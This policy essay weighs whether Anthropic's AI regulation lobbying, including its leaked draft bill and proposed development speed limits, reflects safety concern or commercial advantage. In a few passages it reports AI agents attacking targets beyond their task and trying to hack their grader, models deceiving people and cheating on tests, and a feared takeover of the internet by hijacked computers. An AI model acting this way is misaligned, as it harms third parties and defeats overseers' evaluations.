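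Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. The duties would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter commentary on the essay, reports that the proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

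The last principle could matter most for smaller rivals. In September, Amodei suggested two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or it could block models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. Parekh explains that by November Amodei preferred the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer.

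The two methods would have opposite effects on competition. A limit on computing power would constrain the companies with the most of it, including Anthropic, and a small lab might never reach the limit. A capability threshold would apply to any developer whose model reached it. A large developer with hundreds of security staff might pass the test and continue, while a smaller one with an equally good model had to wait until it could afford the same protection. Parekh compares the combination of testing and blocking to a license to train, and licenses have often benefited established companies.

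Amodei's reason for the change is still good. A limit on computing power would slow a careful company and a reckless one equally. Followers would also have an advantage if the leaders published their safety methods, since followers could copy the techniques without paying to invent them. Security is harder to copy, because every company needs its own staff and protected computers.

### Would a mandatory wait protect the leaders?

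Whether the rules would burden smaller rivals depends largely on who has to wait. Suppose the leading developer is 90 days ahead of a competitor, and each needs 180 days to build a new generation of models. If a 60-day wait applied only to the leader, its lead would shrink to 30 days after one generation, and after two it would be 30 days behind. The rule would then delay the other company instead, so the two would stay close together.

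If both had to wait, each generation would take 240 days instead of 180. The competitor would remain 90 days behind, giving the leader just as long to sell the best model before its competitor matched it. But developers would make less technical progress in 90 days, so the competitor's models would be closer in quality to the leader's. These figures exaggerate the delay, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

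Another reason to expect the leader to lose more is that it can use the strongest model to speed up its own research and build an even stronger one. If that process accelerates, a small lead could become permanent. A mandatory wait interrupts the process when the leader benefits most, while a follower using a weaker model gives up less.

A small lab exempt from the wait could in principle gain the most time, but it might not be able to use that time because it would still need chips and researchers. If it learned mainly by studying the leaders' released models, slower releases would also give it less to learn from.

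In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An agreement that kept every company in its current position would benefit the company in front.

Anthropic has, however, started to slow down alone. It will not use a model that advances the frontier to improve future models until 14 days after training, and it has postponed training its next generation by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month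 lead.

That puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage and gives competitors an opening. The voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, though he called it an experiment that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Waiting 90 days alone could erase Anthropic's entire lead.

### Chip export controls

Anthropic also supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking tools. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review export licenses for sensitive chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

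These bills would protect the leading AI companies from Chinese labs that trail them, as the bills' supporters say. Amodei argued in 2025 that the greatest risk to American leadership in AI was filling China's data centers with American chips. A Chinese lab with fewer advanced chips would take longer to catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The effect on small American developers could be good or bad. If Nvidia sold fewer chips abroad, it might have more to sell at home, which could make computing power cheaper or easier for startups to rent. But startups that adapt Chinese open-weight models would probably wait longer for improved versions. American open-weight developers could win some of those startups as customers, and so could Anthropic.

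The controls do not fit well with the theory that large American companies are working together against small ones. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove all three bills from the annual defense legislation. Anthropic resigned from the association over the request. Conservative groups such as Heritage Action supported the bills. Anthropic has also given up some sales by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

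### Where Anthropic and its large competitors disagree

Anthropic has disagreed with its main competitors on several subjects, including chips. Axios noted in September that Anthropic had also differed from OpenAI and Google on AI safety legislation. In the Senate talks, for example, Anthropic was more worried than OpenAI about letting the industry regulate itself.

The same difference appeared on November 30, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They wanted companies to share limits on AI capabilities and raise them only as they proved their safeguards. As Parekh points out, they specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Amodei wanted Congress to act and wanted an agency that could stop a training run. OpenAI's proposal would give small companies no new legal duties, but the largest developers would set the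 limits, and startups would have little say.

Anthropic has also asked legislators not to give developers immunity in return for compliance. Under its framework, a company that followed every federal rule could still be sued under state law. Only large developers would be subject to those rules, so only they could have earned immunity. Anthropic is therefore opposing a benefit for itself and its largest competitors, and small developers would lose nothing.

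Anthropic's position on preemption could cost small companies more. In 2025 Amodei wrote that he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted preemption only if Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the strictest in Anthropic's framework, and then only for the subjects those rules covered. In November Amodei described a federal law as mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," according to Parekh.

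The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but they could still regulate how businesses use AI. Most small companies would be exempt from the frontier rules, so this part of the bill would save them little.

State laws on the *use* of AI can burden smaller companies more than they burden Anthropic. A startup that sells hiring software in 20 states may have to follow 20 sets of rules, and Anthropic can pay for that legal work much more easily. A broad federal ban on such laws would relieve the startup, but Anthropic opposes one. Consumer groups and state officials often oppose it too, because the state rules protect people whom Congress has not protected. Anthropic's opposition to a ban may cost small companies that don't train models more than any of its other positions, even though it has nothing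 to do with frontier safety.

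## What did Anthropic's leaked draft bill show?

In 2026 Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill on AI safety and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on October 16. The draft is the best public evidence of what the company's lobbyists ask for in private. It would have made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's. The disputed provisions would have done much less to hurt smaller developers, and some would have helped them.

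The harshest critics were AI safety advocates, who would normally be Anthropic's allies. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-promoting lab, was now on the defensive.

### From an evaluator's warning to a court order

The draft would have required outside evaluators to check AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws partly on Politico's report, describes the first steps. An evaluator would register with the Commerce Department and then assess a lab. The lab could pay for the assessment if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

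The department could not then order the lab to withdraw the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under the draft, a judge with no background in machine learning would have to decide from scratch whether, for example, a model's safeguards against biological misuse were good enough.

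The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Imminence may be the hardest of these conditions to prove. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster within the next five years. The expected loss is $5 billion, five times the draft's figure, but the department would struggle to persuade a judge that the disaster was imminent. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns risks like this, whose timing nobody can predict.

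The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could still consider that harm, but requiring the court to weigh only the harm of blocking the model would give the developer's lawyers an argument that the department's lawyers would lack.

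### Evaluators without a license

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected to the draft's treatment of evaluators. It set no standards for them and required no license, so they could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The rule against tying fees to results would not prevent this, because an evaluator who is strict with a lab still gets the agreed fee but may not get the next contract.

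Anthropic's own framework from June included better ways to keep evaluators independent, such as paying them from a common fund and assigning them to labs at random. Letting each lab choose and pay its evaluator is simpler to write into a bill, and perhaps easier to pass, but it gives up most of that independence.

The weakness would matter more because, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the evaluator a lab had picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that lab. If that evaluator missed a danger, the Commerce Department might never learn enough to go to court.

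The department could not fix this later, because the draft did not let it set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary of commerce the power to license evaluators and make rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time."

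### How hard should it be to block a model?

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics over the weekend after the leak. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said it needed safeguards against abuse, but he agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used."

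Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. He argued that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

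Amodei defended the court process in December. He wrote that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never have to develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving them too easily. He argued that an agency that has to explain its decisions to a court tends to be more careful and, in practice, stricter.

That may be true of some agencies, but Amodei named none. The Food and Drug Administration is an obvious problem for his argument, because it can keep a drug off the market and few people think it approves drugs carelessly. Amodei also compared only the two extremes. A law could let the government suspend a model immediately but require it to justify the suspension to a judge within days. That would impose the discipline he wants while keeping the model out of use. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are closer to this.

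Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary power. Lawfare recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Mowshowitz took this as proof that the government could already take a model down, but only in a "terrible ad hoc fashion." Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it.

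It is less clear that the draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of what the administration did in June. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it did not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. These descriptions can both be right if the bar applied only to suspensions for catastrophic risk. In that case, the administration could have taken the same action again, and the draft would mainly have restrained a future government that wanted to stop a model for safety reasons.

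The size of the threshold caused less trouble, partly because Anthropic had not invented it. Cimino said it came directly from California law, did not free companies from liability, and should probably be reconsidered. But California uses these numbers in a transparency law, where a high threshold means that companies have to publish plans for only the worst dangers. In the draft, the same numbers would limit when the government could act. The court could not use this law to block a model that was likely to kill 40 people next week unless the model also threatened $1 billion in damage, because 40 deaths would fall below the limit for deaths and injuries.

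### What states would lose

The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected. Laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblower protection would have survived, and people could still have sued under state common law.

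The draft resembled the FRONTIER Act in most of these respects, but it went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and concluded that it would probably make such a court order harder to get than it is today. A family could sue for damages after a disaster, but a state court could not suspend the model beforehand.

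Cimino conceded more on preemption than on any other point, calling the draft's language "not precise enough" and promising to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down its own models. Anthropic included preemption, he said, because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that does not limit regulation somewhere.

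That is a fair description of Congress, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's donation to Public First Action, a group the company expected to oppose preemption without stronger federal safeguards. If Hashim is right that the draft was weaker than the bill already before the House, Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating the kind of deal its donation was meant to help defeat. One of the group's allied super PACs had also supported Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law that the draft would have overridden.

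Anthropic's work on the Illinois AI law also makes it unlikely that the company set out to weaken regulation everywhere. Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic had played a key role in passing that law, which he considers the strongest AI law in the country. A more likely explanation for the contradiction between that work and the leaked draft is carelessness, or a willingness to give up state laws for a federal one before the federal one was strong enough to justify the trade.

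### Amodei had not read it

Amodei explained the draft bill on X in early December, replying to a critic who thought Anthropic's actions did not match its public positions. A full Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked to see the Advanced AI Framework as a bill, and that he told his team to write one because he wanted to show that the company was serious. He did not consider the bill a complete plan for AI legislation, or even a first draft of one.

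He took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a finished bill, and the text was too broad on preemption. He had not read it himself. If this had been a major attempt to pass a law, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with legislators. He did something similar in 2024 for SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, when he worked on the text for many hours a day over several weeks and drafted several alternative structures.

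This is believable, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wants, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic asked Congress for. A staff member who received the document could not have known that Amodei had never opened it, and a busy office can copy a clause into a real bill even if its author meant it only as a starting point. Mowshowitz similarly thought that by September it was a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this text as a template, because the first proposal tends to shape the compromise.

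Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had asked for the same things in private as in its published proposals. But he had just acknowledged a difference on preemption, and the federal rules that the draft offered in exchange for it were weaker than those the framework called for. The gap is smaller on blocking deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, proposed a power to block dangerous deployments and safeguards against its misuse, and allowed for a lighter approach at first. The draft kept the power in name and included ample safeguards.

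In the same statement, Amodei said he had read public choice theory, the economics of how people pursue their interests through politics, to see whether the accusation of regulatory capture made sense. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense. He dismissed the idea too quickly. Congressional offices asked Anthropic to turn its own proposals into legislative language, and its draft had gaps that favored frontier developers, which is a common way for an industry to shape the law that governs it.

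No revised bill had appeared in public when Amodei wrote. Cimino had promised in October to update the language, but by December Amodei was not sure that Anthropic would draft any more. He thought an informal framework might be a better way to work with Congress, because members could take ideas from it for their own bills. Anthropic would then support those bills or propose changes, depending on how well they matched the principles in his November essay.

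### Which developers would the draft cover?

The accusation that Anthropic wants to squeeze out small companies depends on which companies would have to follow the rules. The public argument over the leak was about enforcement and does not establish which ones the draft covered.

The draft probably left most small companies out. Cimino and Amodei both described it as the framework turned into legislative language, and the framework exempts small companies through its revenue and spending tests. If the definition came from California's law along with the damage figures, small companies would again escape the main duties, as Anthropic thought they should when it endorsed that law. But the draft's preemption clause departs from the framework, so this is an inference.

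Under the draft, the court had to consider harm to "the frontier developer." That term on its own includes anyone who trains a large enough model, whatever their revenue, in both California's law and the FRONTIER Act. If the draft used the term the same way, a startup with a very large model could have faced a blocking order even if it was exempt from the other duties.

### Could the draft shield Anthropic and also burden its rivals?

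A company can want both protection from the government and a way to hinder its competitors, but these aims usually call for different laws. A rule raises a rival's costs only if it is expensive to follow and the government enforces it. A rule that is cheap to follow and hard to enforce protects the rival too.

Suppose one of the self-certified evaluators that Bullock criticized would charge $500,000 a year, a licensed one would charge $5 million, and every covered lab would pay the same rates. Using the cheaper evaluator would save a lab with $600 million in revenue 0.75% of that revenue, compared with 0.009% for a company with $50 billion. The loophole would therefore help the smaller lab far more in proportion to its size, which is not what one would expect from a company trying to drive that lab out.

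The high bar for blocking would also have protected smaller labs, perhaps more than Anthropic. An official with broad discretion can favor companies with allies in the White House, and a small lab may have none. It would do better before a judge bound by a published standard, if it could afford the lawyers. Preemption would also have helped smaller labs, since a lab with a small legal department gains more from following one law instead of three.

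Capturing a regulator also benefits a company only if the regulator has something valuable to grant, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not license evaluators, define safety or stop a model by itself, so a large developer would have gained very little by capturing it.

Still, parts of the draft could have served both interests. The clearest case is the instruction to weigh the harm a blocking order would cause. If two models were equally dangerous, but one had 50 million users and the other had 20,000, withdrawing the first would disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies, and its developer could call many customers who depended on it to testify. The smaller developer could argue that an order would destroy its whole business, which the draft also counts as harm, but it could show much less harm to users and the public. A judge might reasonably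 block only the smaller developer's model. This would protect Anthropic and leave a rival exposed, even though nothing in the law's text treated them differently.

Weak evaluations could have a similar effect, because an unknown developer would lose the chance to prove itself with a respected test.

If the draft covered medium-sized labs, its company security rules might have been the largest burden on those rivals. Hashim thought these rules were good, and that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in how it dealt with automated AI research and containment failures.

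These effects are real but small compared with the protection the draft would have given every frontier developer, including OpenAI, Google and any smaller lab the law covered. The draft fits the theory that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government much better than the theory that it was attacking smaller companies. Mowshowitz drew that conclusion in a passage that Hashim quotes, writing that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

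The changes safety advocates want would make the bill harder on smaller developers. Licensed evaluators would charge more, and states that set their own standards for evaluators would add legal work. An agency that could suspend a model before a hearing would most threaten a company with one product and a few months of cash. Congress could reduce these burdens by charging the largest developers for the evaluations and giving smaller labs a quick hearing. Without such measures, Brad Knott could attack a bill that addressed the safety critics' objections more easily than the leaked one.

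## Is Anthropic's motive safety or commercial advantage?

Anthropic's critics think that its fear of AI, whether real or exaggerated, is useful to a company that wants to stay ahead. The $40 million is poor evidence of either motive. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $40 million in about five and a half hours. It could afford to spend that much out of sincere conviction or on an attempt to hold back competitors that was unlikely to work.

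### Anthropic's case

When it announced the first donation in February, Anthropic described two dangers. People could misuse AI, as some already did to automate cyberattacks, and might later use it to make weapons. The models could also do harm that their users did not intend and could not control. Anthropic denied that the policies it wanted were for its own benefit or would hold back smaller developers. It said they would mean more scrutiny of "companies like ours, not less."

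By July, Anthropic had a more specific example in its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company released the model only to selected security teams, so they could fix the flaws before attackers exploited them. A model like that shows why Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. If a developer publishes tests showing that its model can break into hospitals, the public learns of the danger, but the developer can still release the model.

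In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, and he feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, but it is specific enough to check by September 2027.

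Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models can deceive people and cheat on tests, so he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to make the next ones much safer.

### Why Anthropic says it needs a law

Troy Downing said that worried executives could simply stop, but a company that does so alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the problem after a standard example in game theory. Suppose two labs can each slow down or race, and the first lab scores the results like this:

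| | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| First lab races | 4 | 1 |

The first lab does better by racing, whatever the other lab does. If the other lab has the same scores, both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. A law that made both slow down could get them the higher score.

But companies that want to keep prices high have the same problem. Each would gain by undercutting the others, so all of them might welcome a government ban on undercutting. The dilemma explains why Anthropic would want a binding rule, but the payoff of 3 in the table could represent either a safer world or higher profits.

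OpenAI's leaders and staff also talked about slowing down. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Neither had any reason to help Anthropic beat OpenAI, though both companies might gain from rules that protected large labs.

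Amodei argued in November that a company can do some good without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top." When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His motives are especially hard to judge because, if Anthropic has to be successful to make the industry safer, it can defend almost any profitable decision as a safety measure.

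### The argument that fear is a strategy

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, though his critics disagree about what is wrong. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks Anthropic is using fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate startups and open models. He repeated the charge in August on the podcast he cohosts, after the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world.

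Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense," and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. A remark from unnamed witnesses is weak evidence, but Sacks can make his argument without it. His argument assumes that only Anthropic can comply easily, which is doubtful because OpenAI and Google can also afford auditors.

Sacks's better argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute," while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize." If Sacks is right, a sincere regulator could still do great harm by leaving AI in a few hands. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks AI naturally concentrates economic power because it needs so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this because people still need computers to run them.

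Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, made a more detailed version of the capture argument in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a maker of brand-name drugs that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generics. He objected that a ten-person startup could not cope with the compliance rules Amodei wants, but Anthropic's framework would almost certainly exempt such a startup.

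Miller's point about open models is stronger, since Amodei once told senators that these models were "going down a very dangerous path." But in August Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open models and dealt with their particular risks. Miller also argues that chip export controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. If so, Anthropic is supporting a policy that will eventually strengthen its Chinese competitors, which would be a mistake rather than a way to protect its market.

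### Who writes the rules?

Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who often writes about business and government, thinks "capture" is the wrong word. The term suggests that an industry took over an agency that once served the public. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business has no need to capture the regulations because it is their "father," though he still considers the result robbery.

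This claim is close to Stigler's view that industries acquire the regulation that governs them. It is easier to check than a claim about Amodei's feelings, and part of it is true, since Anthropic helped shape California's revenue exemption and drafted a federal bill. But helping to write a rule doesn't show that the rule favors Anthropic, and the California exemption helps small companies.

### Does Anthropic need protection or a rest?

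Some critics look to Anthropic's finances instead. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" (a market with only a few sellers). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a critic of the leaked draft, counts $500 billion in Anthropic's deals for computing power, almost eight years of revenue at the August pace. Anthropic might struggle to pay for those deals if cheaper competitors took its customers.

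But Doescher's argument allows an exception, and Anthropic qualified for it until at least August. Its annualized revenue had risen from $47 billion in May to $65 billion. If that growth slows, the argument will become more convincing, and investors should be more suspicious of any rule that makes it harder to enter the market.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for The American Prospect, that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much. If every leading lab delayed training its next model, each could save money without losing customers to the others. The labs would then have a commercial reason to slow down together even if smaller companies weren't harmed.

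Financial pressure to slow down explains OpenAI's behavior better than Anthropic's. Anthropic reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter before August, on more than $11.5 billion in revenue. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so the company may still have been short of cash, but it was not obviously desperate for a slowdown. Its computing deals also make a slowdown less attractive, since it may have to pay for chips whether or not it uses them to train a new model.

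### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, so customers would get less for their money.

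The plaintiffs say the companies did most of the coordinating on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government for help.

Publicly praising an essay does not amount to agreeing to restrict output. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made a commitment, not just that they expressed similar opinions. A more promising lead might be a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a standards organization to regulate themselves, which Wimbish and Dayen cite as evidence of "cartelization." Such an organization could still be lawful, depending on what it did.

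Amodei had anticipated the problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them. Making that request in a public essay is evidence against a secret cartel, though companies that wanted to collude would also want the government's permission to talk.

The suit doesn't challenge Anthropic's political spending. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also think the danger is real. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares Amodei's fear but distrusts his solution. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

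### The case for sincerity

Amodei answered Sacks and Baker in a post on X in August. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians see almost all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He called both views too simple, because a rule's effect depends on what it requires. He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors," and he pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and capability.

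This answers Sacks better than a declaration of good intentions would, because anyone can compare it with the proposals. The thresholds mostly support him on startups, but less so on mid-sized labs.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, offers the fullest defense. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he observes that experts with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, now campaign about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

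Some people also risked or gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress in September, probably gave up millions of dollars.

Alexander's best evidence is that Amodei was discussing AI risk and cooperation between labs years before Anthropic was founded in 2021. He could not have invented these ideas to protect the company or to rescue its finances in 2026. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser who outlined a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race.

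Amodei has voiced worries about AI for 13 years, which makes it very hard to believe that he is faking his fear. That record is weaker evidence about the rules he chooses, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the solution that suits his company.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, defends regulation without relying on Amodei's character. He repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn concedes that large restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but he notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and argues that food safety laws leave their customers better off. The comparison is limited, because a rule that closed 30 restaurants would have little effect on San Francisco, whereas one that stopped two or three AI labs could remove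 much of the competition at the frontier.

### People who accept both motives

Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Good intentions don't reassure Karpf because, as he wrote in a newsletter, Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned" (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

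Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because the government would require its competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. That is true of some testing and auditing, but not of every proposal. The government could also block Anthropic's own models, and embedding evaluators was still a plan, which Amodei announced in the same essay where he proposed making it compulsory.

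Karpf is more persuasive on how those evaluators might lose their independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Even if everyone acts in good faith, an evaluator who sits in the same office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish.

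Some safety advocates also doubt Anthropic, though they agree that AI is dangerous. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company that chooses to build such a risky technology has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah of The New Republic supports regulation for different reasons but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

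### What each motive would predict

Anthropic may have both motives, so the useful question is which one it puts first when they conflict. Evidence helps answer this only if it is much more likely under one answer than the other. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic puts safety first. If a company that put safety first had a 60% chance of making the donations, and a company that put profit first had a 50% chance, the donations should raise the observer's estimate only to about 55%. A different action, with a 40% chance for the safety-first company and a 10% chance for the profit-first one, should raise it to 80%.

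| | If safety usually wins | If commercial advantage usually wins |
|---|---|---|
| Costly positions | Anthropic gives up revenue or time even when competitors don't | Anthropic accepts costs when its rivals bear more |
| Small firms | It exempts them unless their models are dangerous | It sets thresholds that catch likely challengers |
| Private lobbying | It asks for rules at least as strong as in public | It asks for weaker enforcement against itself |
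| Before a stock listing | It keeps warning and delays products if necessary | It reassures investors and keeps to its schedule |

In October Amodei answered Calvin's criticism by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He also cited a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the contribution was worth about $48 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, or about 1,200 times the donations to Public First Action.

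Some of these decisions are better evidence of motive than others. The gift of stock is very hard to explain as a way of making money, but a company can be generous without being cautious, and goodwill is useful to one about to list its shares. The biological filters and the Mythos delay are better evidence about safety because they directly limited what Anthropic could sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Support for chip controls is the weakest evidence, since the controls slow Chinese competitors as well as reducing the danger Amodei describes.

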